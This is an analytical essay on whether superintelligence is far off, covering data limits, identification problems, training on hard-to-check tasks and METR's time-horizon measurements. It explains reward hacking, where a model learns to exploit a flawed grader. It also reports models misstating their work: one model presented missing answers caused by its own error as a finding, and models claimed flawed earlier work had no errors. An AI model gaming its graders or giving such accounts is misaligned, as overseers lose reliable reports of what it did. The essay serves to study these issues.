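Nobody can run this test properly yet. Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes as one of the largest models trained only on historical text, has 13 billion parameters. Its makers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*, reports that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. DeepSeek used about 127 times as many for V4. A failure by such a small model would show little about larger ones, and a success might come from later knowledge that leaked into the old text, for example through a modern edition. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that asks a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model can recall events from after its cutoff date, its training text contains later material.

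*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which a model with 110 million parameters learned astronomy from texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model sometimes produced fragmentary statements about a moving Earth, but these did not form an argument for a Sun-centred system. The experiment does not show what a larger model could do.

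Researchers can test current models on invented physical laws that no textbook contains. Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this way in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in an unfamiliar world. It had to infer the rules, state them precisely, use them to predict new events and check its own work for errors. In one world, force equalled mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart under a steady push would move at a steady speed and stop as soon as the push stopped. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in one that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented one.

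In that last world, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often calculated the wrong amount because they reverted to ordinary physics. In at least two-thirds of the cases where their earlier work contained an error, they reported that it had none. These results support a weak version of the abstraction barrier, in which familiar concepts make it harder for a model to keep using new ones. They count against a strong version, because the models sometimes built a working theory around a false law of motion. However, the task was to find a single rule in a dozen helpful descriptions, which is much easier than inventing general relativity.

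AI's record of real discoveries is also mixed. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. In July 2026 they could list AI examples of the first two but none of the third, where human examples include calculus and field theory. They attribute this recent trend partly to developers' choices to build many systems that predict well and few that find principles. AI might also invent a framework that people could not interpret and so might not recognise as a discovery.

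The philosophical case for the barrier, made by Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, is weaker than the practical one. He argues that computation cannot produce new basic concepts without a being that experiences the world and connects symbols to it. But *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which examines his argument closely, says he is mainly disputing the claim that AI systems can be conscious. Even if they cannot be, a further argument is needed to show that only a conscious being can find a useful new concept. AlphaZero found strong ways to play chess without learning from human games, and presumably without experiencing anything.

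Existing concepts may also have consequences that their inventors don't recognise. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of Einstein's equations, which did not allow a static universe filled with matter. Einstein changed them in 1917 to avoid this conclusion, and in 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are receding. An AI that only worked out the consequences of human ideas could therefore make discoveries that humans had missed or refused to accept. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even if the barrier limited every individual AI, a large group of them might still outperform any human organisation.

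If AI does need new concepts from raw observation, it will have to test them in physical experiments, which can go no faster than the chemical reactions or living things involved. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. Progress would then depend partly on the speed of experiments, which would cause serious delays in biology and materials science but matter much less in mathematics or software.

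### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Some data is missing because nobody could have collected it. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, study what economists call identification problems, which are gaps in knowledge that do not shrink as a sample grows. They give the example of an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. The true level of support is

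(support among respondents × share who responded) + (support among the rest × share who did not)

With a response rate of 1.3%, supporters who responded make up 0.7% of the people called. The poll doesn't measure support among the other 98.7%, so total support could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Calling ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the same share responded. Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do, and a more intelligent pollster with the same data would still have to assume something to get one.

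Pollsters can at least follow up the people who didn't answer, and the election eventually shows the result. But counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened after a different choice, can never be observed. If a patient takes one drug, nobody can see how the same patient would have done on the other. An ideal randomised trial avoids this problem for averages, because chance alone decides who gets which drug, but in real trials people drop out or don't take the treatment. Business records similarly show what followed a merger but not what would have followed if the firms had stayed apart.

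Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI methods will do better than humans at finding credible assumptions to fill these gaps, though they allow that some future approach might. They show that intelligence cannot replace missing observations, which is an important limit on what a superintelligence could do. This limit gives little reason to expect superintelligence later, because superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans, who face the same limit. An AI could surpass human experts by designing better trials, keeping more patients in them and being honest about what the results leave open, but it would still have to wait for the trials to finish.

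### What Forethought's replies assume

Forethought agrees that today's methods would need enormous amounts of data to learn every job, but mainly replies that AI will not have to use them. Once AI has automated AI research, it could invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and a few months of recordings would then be enough.

The reply depends on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero could learn either game. Developers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, but people now use it to learn physics. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could develop learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, such as accounting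 software and computer games, and keep those that transfer well.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks each occupation needs a new learning algorithm. But it assumes that AI can automate AI research before it has the better algorithm. Forethought admits that a lack of data could delay this step, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on research judgement. The reply also assumes that digital tasks are varied enough to show which algorithm will work elsewhere. Reed doubts this, since evolution tested human learning on real problems. Evidence from earlier algorithms supports Forethought on this point, though none of those algorithms had to learn from results that take years to appear.

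The reply also depends on the necessary data existing and its owners agreeing to share it. A better algorithm would cut the months of recording needed in a chip factory, perhaps to weeks, but developers would still need access to the factory. For most jobs, better sample efficiency would therefore make the delay caused by missing data short, but the delay would remain long where the results of a decision take years to appear.

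Forethought's other reply is that progress could still accelerate. Above the human level, AI must make its own data and master its own inventions at every stage. If this handicap is the same each time, every stage takes longer than it otherwise would, but each can still be shorter than the one before. In the fast pattern from *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed takes 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took one year, ten doublings would take 3.2 years. Data problems that made every doubling 50% longer would raise the total to 4.9 years, but progress would still accelerate.

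The result changes if the handicap grows. If data problems multiply the length of the first doubling by 1.5, the second by 1.5 squared, and so on, each doubling takes 5% longer than the last, and all ten take almost 19 years. In this example, progress keeps accelerating only if the multiplier grows by less than about 43% from one doubling to the next. The reply also depends on progress accelerating without the handicap, so it doesn't help a forecaster who already expected each doubling to take longer than the last.

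Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Data problems could shrink, because better AI researchers should also be better at making data and learning from less of it. They are most likely to grow in fields where people must judge the data, because people will find it increasingly hard to assess work that is better than they could do themselves.

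## Training on tasks whose results are hard to check

An AI can learn from its own attempts only if something can tell good attempts from bad. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds. Experts need far longer to judge a research plan or a business strategy, and they often disagree. The real outcome may take years to appear. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time think AI will therefore stay weaker at planning and strategy than at mathematics.

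### How training on checkable tasks works

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a task, such as a theorem to prove, and the model attempts it several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program scores every attempt, usually with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training procedure then works out each attempt's "advantage", which measures how much better it was than the rest of the group:

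advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Finally, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in better-than-average attempts more likely and the words in the others less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. Suppose two of eight proofs are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct proof has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.58. The procedure also discourages large changes in a single update and penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier version.

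A model can learn to write proofs without being shown correct ones, but only if it sometimes finds one itself. If it makes eight attempts at a task and all of them fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Developers therefore need many tasks that are difficult but that the model can sometimes solve, each with a score they can trust.

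Theorem proving suits this method very well. The task is to prove a statement written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program verifies that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. If a check takes ten seconds, a thousand computers can score a million attempts in under three hours.

It is hard to train an AI to choose which research projects a laboratory should fund. An expert who needed half an hour to assess each plan would take 250 working years to assess a million. The laboratory could instead judge the plans by their results, but projects take years to finish, and good ones sometimes fail through bad luck. Distinguishing reliably between a method of choosing that succeeds 55% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time would take about 400 projects chosen by each method. Even after a clear success, it is hard to know which of the hundreds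 of decisions along the way led to it.

Most jobs involve some results that are easy to check and some that are hard to check. Tests can show that a program works but not that other people will be able to maintain it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested this limitation of tests as one reason why software developers in a METR trial worked more slowly when they used AI models from early 2025, even though one model from that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could complete test tasks that took people about an hour.

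### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics has the most reliable checks of any field, and AI has gone furthest beyond humans there. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

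On 6 October, OpenAI published the largest batch, an unreleased model's results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42% of the problems. It withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

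OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing useful on about nine in ten. This hardly matters when a program can pick out the successes. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. But advice that was right 9% of the time would be worthless to someone who couldn't tell which advice was right. Checkable results therefore help when people use a model as well as when they train it.

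Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which suggests that AI doesn't mostly search huge numbers of cases for exceptions to conjectures. In djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

One of the October results concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Each frequency depends on every measurement in the signal, so the obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, puts alternate measurements into two sets, transforms each set separately, and combines the answers in about n steps. It splits each set the same way until only single measurements remain, which takes about n log n steps in total. A million measurements can be halved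 about 20 times, so the calculation takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

OpenAI's model found a method that takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 operations. For a million measurements, the method saves less than one operation by this formula, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use it soon. The method matters because it proves that n log n is not the limit. On 24 November, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, OpenAI proved that the transform needs at least about n × √(log n) operations in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, and that this many is enough. For a million measurements that is 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors. A computer has checked the proof in Lean.

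AI already finds solutions to open mathematical problems faster than all mathematicians together used to, so superhuman reasoning in mathematics is not decades away.

Even formal mathematics requires some judgement. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians wanted to know. When the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a list of the problems that Paul Erdős posed, he had to work out the most sensible version of each one that Erdős had stated ambiguously (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Judgements about which problems are worth studying are even harder to score.

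### How well models judge

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on coding and optimisation tasks, but do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the AI designs useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

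Models have improved, however. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass this bar even if METR wouldn't want to use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a narrower kind of judgement in *TASTE*. Models had to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the third scored lower.

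With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the results can't show that any of these models did better or worse than chance. They do show a clear gap between models and people, and no sign that newer models are closing it. Even people who understand the subject disagree with the labels almost a quarter of the time, so the labels themselves are an uncertain target.

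Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of the requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

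Some of their mistakes were failures of judgement that a test of coding ability would miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too few words, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information.

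*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests in November. Again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

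Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, so the absence of any pass understates what models can do. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The best average score also rose by 17 points in about a month, which suggests that models improved if the tasks in the two rounds were similarly hard.

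### The evaluation problem

Weak judgement may persist because developers cannot train it the way they train proof-writing. Genewein and colleagues call the obstacle the evaluation problem. A score for hard-to-check work only estimates its quality, and strong optimisation exploits the estimate's flaws. Human graders also cannot reliably rank work beyond their own level.

A flawed grader can look reliable in small tests and then fail in a large training run. Suppose that one research plan in 10,000 is excellent and gets full marks, but the grader also gives full marks to worthless plans that use an impressive-sounding argument, which appears in one plan in 1,000. If a developer keeps the best of ten attempts, the argument will turn up only about 1% of the time, and the grader will seem to work well. But 10,000 attempts will include about ten plans with the bad argument and one excellent plan,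 all with full marks. Training on those scores teaches the model to use the argument. This is called reward hacking, and it gets worse as the search gets more thorough.

Human graders' verdicts also carry less information as the work becomes harder to judge. A developer needs about ten times as many comparisons to get a reliable majority verdict from graders who pick the better of two answers 60% of the time as from graders who do so 77% of the time. If graders are right 51% of the time, the developer needs about a thousand times as many as at 77%. These figures hold only if graders' mistakes are independent. If most graders share a preference for confident writing, more comparisons only teach the model to write confidently.

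People can still recognise superhuman work when the outcome is plain. For example, a weaker chess player can see that AlphaZero won. The evaluation problem is therefore worst where outcomes take years or people dispute what counts as success. It matters less in trading or engineering, where people can check whether a fund made money or a bridge design passed its load tests.

### Substitutes for a reliable check

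One remedy is a rubric, a list of specific requirements that experts write once and a model can apply to any number of attempts. A rubric for research plans might require a hypothesis, a comparison group and a cost estimate. Partial credit helps training, because a pass-or-fail score would give most attempts at a hard task the same zero. But Yang and colleagues stress that such scores remain proxies for the real aim. In Epoch's results, even the leading models' work met only 65% of the requirements, and all of it would have needed rejection or revision if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models did well mainly on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Training on a rubric like this could raise the score a lot before it produced usable work.

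Developers can also ask a model to grade the work without a fixed list of criteria. Model graders are cheap and can run continuously, but they need the judgement that they are supposed to teach. Models did worse than humans at two such grading tasks, scoring philosophical arguments and choosing between safety proposals. In Epoch's November test, models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. A developer who used such a grader would be training the next model to have the same preferences.

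Some methods use no grader and treat the answer that most of a model's attempts give as correct. This works when the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. But if five of eight attempts make the same mistake, training makes that mistake more likely.

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Researchers hope that a flaw is easier to recognise when an opponent points it out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to questions about it, and judges who could not read the story chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. However, each question had a known answer, and the debaters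 could quote the story as evidence. Two models arguing about a research direction have no such text to quote, because the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet.

In a related approach, AI agents propose hypotheses and compete in a tournament to have theirs ranked highest. Genewein and colleagues cite a system that does this to look for new uses of existing drugs. The ranking can shorten the list of candidates, but laboratory tests still have to show which ones work.

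Developers might also give an AI an open-ended goal and let it set its own tasks. In one version that Yang and colleagues describe, a model proposes problems for another to solve and adjusts their difficulty as the solver improves. This addresses the shortage of tasks at the right level, but an invented task is still useless for training if nobody can evaluate the result. Yang and colleagues also warn that the tasks may become repetitive, or that the models may adapt to each other without improving by any independent standard. The successes that Genewein and colleagues list include faster ways to multiply matrices and better chip circuits, both found through open-ended searches whose results a computer could measure.

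### Does skill at proofs carry over to judgement?

If training on checkable tasks also improves judgement, developers may not need to solve the evaluation problem first. There is a good argument that it should. A mathematician working on an open problem must choose among many approaches without knowing which will work. Training rewards only the finished proof, yet models have learned to choose well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric shape with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Habits such as trying several approaches and doubting a neat answer would also be useful in business or politics.

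METR's higher ratings for evaluation design and the rise in Epoch's scores fit this view. There is also some doubt about whether checkability explains the pattern of strengths and weaknesses at all. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis of METR's records of AI agents at work, tested several explanations of why agents do so much better on some tasks than on others and found little or no support for any of them. It attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, so the result is weak evidence that checkability doesn't matter.

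Other evidence suggests that transfer is poor. By November 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, while new models did no better than chance at choosing between safety proposals. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. METR (2026) separately judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

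Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of tasks that models complete inside these companies with the length that benchmark trends predict. At an 80% success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, and he argues that the gap is growing. These ratios probably overstate how much the difficulty of checking results matters, because real tasks also involve unfamiliar software, missing background and unclear instructions, any of which can make a model fail at work that is easy to check.

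The evidence suggests that skills learned on tasks with easily checked results transfer partly, and with a considerable lag, to tasks whose results are hard to check. In sixteen months, AI went from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In roughly the same period, the evaluations it designed went from clearly inadequate to borderline. If that pace continued, AI's judgement would reach the level of good professionals within a few years, which would delay superintelligence, but not by decades.

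Whether the pace can continue depends on what caused the improvement. Developers train models on many kinds of data at once, including work that experts have written or graded, so the models' better judgement may not have come from training on mathematics and coding. If it did, judgement could keep improving after it passes the experts' level. If it came mainly from expert grading, progress should slow as models approach the graders' level. Models are still below that level on most of these tests, so their scores so far fit either explanation.

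## Planning and working over long periods

Judgement is hard to train partly because results come late, which is a problem even when they are easy to check. If a piece of software took three months to build, a failed test does little to show which decision was the mistake. Research programmes, lawsuits, chip designs and product launches all take months or years. If AI could learn to handle them only by completing very many of them, superintelligence would be a long way off.

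### One score for thousands of actions

Researchers call the problem of working out which actions caused a result "credit assignment". Reinforcement learning solves it crudely, because rewarding a successful attempt also reinforces any mistakes in it. Mistakes are more common in failures than in successes, so over many attempts the model learns to avoid them. Longer tasks require more attempts because each action has less influence on the result.

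Suppose that checking an assumption early on raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 60%. About 200 attempts with the check and 200 without are enough to show that it helps. In a much longer task, where many other things can go wrong, the same check might raise the chance only from 50% to 51%, and showing that it helps would take about 20,000 attempts of each kind. An effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many attempts, and each attempt at the longer task also takes more time and compute.

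Long attempts are slow as well as expensive. A developer can run thousands of them at once, but if the model improves only between batches, month-long attempts allow at most twelve rounds of improvement a year. The wait is shorter in software, where AI agents usually work several times faster than people, but they can't make a court reach its verdict sooner.

Developers could avoid some of this trial and error by training on records of long projects, but few such records exist. The web holds millions of finished research papers but very little about the failed experiments and changes of plan behind them. Recording people at work provides fewer examples as projects get longer. Ten thousand people working full time for a year could supply 20 million examples of one-hour tasks, 120,000 of one-month projects or 10,000 of one-year projects. Some of the year-long projects would also succeed by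 luck. Programming is again the exception, because public code archives often preserve every change to a program over many years, along with the arguments about it.

### Cotra's formula for long feedback

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

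training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs in the equivalent of one second of human thought. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of rounds of feedback that a model of that size needs. In her worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of thought go into each round. Epoch AI defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse.

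Cotra's central figures were for a model that runs at 10^16 operations per second and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which would need roughly 6.5 × 10^14 rounds of feedback. If each round takes a minute, training takes 3.9 × 10^32 operations. If each round takes 30 days, training takes 1.7 × 10^37 operations, or 43,200 times as many. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers would need another 4.6 years to go from the first figure to the second.

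Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She argued for the long end by analogy with evolution. She thought that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that this ability had evolved through selection on how animals fared over whole lifetimes. Training might likewise need months or years of experience to show which of two similar models learned better.

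The formula probably overstates the training compute needed for long tasks, since a model can learn most of what it needs for a long task by training on short ones. In Cotra's own example, a customer service call lasts several minutes, but most of the difficulty lies in producing sensible English, which a model learns from feedback on every word. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* makes the same point about running a company, where people can learn many of the lessons long before the annual results. Developers can also begin with easy, short versions of a task and lengthen them gradually.

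These methods could save a great deal. If one round of feedback in 10,000 took a month and all the others took a minute, Cotra's formula would give a total only 5.3 times what it gives when every round takes a minute. But that would still mean 65 billion month-long attempts, so in practice the long rounds would have to be far rarer, and nobody knows how rare they can be. Epoch's researcher tentatively concluded that horizon length is too hard to measure for the formula to produce useful forecasts.

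Cotra also underestimated how fast effective compute was growing, according to later data described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Faster growth means that even a training run requiring a lot of compute would become feasible sooner.

### How little information one score contains

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a similar worry by counting information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Ord measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

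In pretraining, the model receives the correct answer after every token. Late in training it already predicts most tokens correctly, so each one provides about three bits of information. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single score, which provides at most one bit. The score provides less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds in one attempt in a hundred, each score provides 0.08 bits on average.

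Training supplies less information per token when tasks are longer. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens on test tasks that take people an hour and a half. Training on tasks like these would supply less than one bit per million tokens, or roughly a millionth of what pretraining supplies for the same computation. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to human working time, a one-month project would take about 110 million tokens to supply the same amount of information.

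Ord presents these figures as upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information in pretraining text, and much of that text is of little use. One bit about whether a plan worked can be more useful than a thousand bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also give partial scores along the way, though Ord doubts a model could get more than a few useful bits from them.

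Ord's second argument uses published results instead of theory. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark charts that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model do 100 times as much thinking on each task. Developers could afford early increases on that scale because they had been spending so little on this kind of training. They no longer spend so little, and another 10,000-fold increase would take four years even if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year.

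Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Later progress also counts against a strong reading of Ord. When he wrote in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete software tasks of a little over two hours about half the time. The best models can now complete tasks roughly twelve times as long. Either developers found ways to get more information from each attempt, or a few well-chosen bits of information can greatly improve a model that already knows a lot.

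Ord's prediction about breadth has held up better. He suggested that reinforcement learning would make models very good at whatever developers trained them on, but would improve their other abilities less than pretraining used to. This is consistent with models being better at mathematics than at judgement.

### How METR measures the time horizon

The figures for task length come from METR, which introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than the AI's own working time, which is generally much shorter than a person's.

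METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and checks the results for cheating.

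Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

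On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

### From one hour to 27

Progress on this measure has been extraordinarily fast.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
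| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public model | Up to 27 hours |

By November 2026, as Kinniment and colleagues found, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. It used to grow much more slowly. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days. (The first and last rows of the table imply 4.2 months, but METR used different tasks for them.)

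These gains are the strongest evidence against the idea that long tasks are a barrier. If learning became much harder as tasks got longer, each doubling should have taken longer than the one before, but doublings have become faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing power and could no longer grow so easily, but none was visible by November.

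The exact horizons are much less certain than the growth rate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test's tasks had become too easy and few were long. For the January 2026 version, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

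In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the times people took on tasks as uncertain. A consistent error in those times, as large as the normal variation between people, would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

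A doubling may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. For AI, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, though difficulty did rise fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress before 2025 less impressive and the growth since March 2025 more impressive, because all of that growth has been beyond the 30-minute mark.

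Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had decided this was much too low. METR's November figure is quite close to her original prediction, though it was measured on harder tasks than she had in mind.

### What the trend leaves out

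METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. The same kind of program can be used to train a model, so developers have probably trained their models on very similar work. In a list of the measure's limitations, one of the original METR paper's main authors says this makes it hard to design a scorable test that doesn't overstate models' abilities.

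Horizons in other fields can be far shorter than in software. METR found similar figures for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models' vision is poor. One estimate put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons in these fields have also grown exponentially, so a field that is 100 times behind would need almost seven doublings to reach software's current horizon. That would take two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or nearly four at the older pace of seven months.

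Length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for some work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, though expensive jobs presumably take longer. METR's author could not explain the result.

Real jobs also depend on knowledge that a test leaves out. METR bases its two-hour tasks on what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because people who know a project well work much faster on it. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. None of the tasks in the original set involved working with other people, although most months-long projects do. It is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an AI that does three years' worth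 of labour alone, or one that needs a manager's advice every week.

Estimates of how much all this matters in practice differ. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that benchmark horizons are dozens of times too long. However, he infers the horizons from models' scores on Epoch's general index instead of using METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the inference. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks at AI companies at a factor of only two or three. On either estimate, a company can't hand over 27-hour jobs to a model with a 27-hour horizon on the test, particularly as half the attempts would fail.

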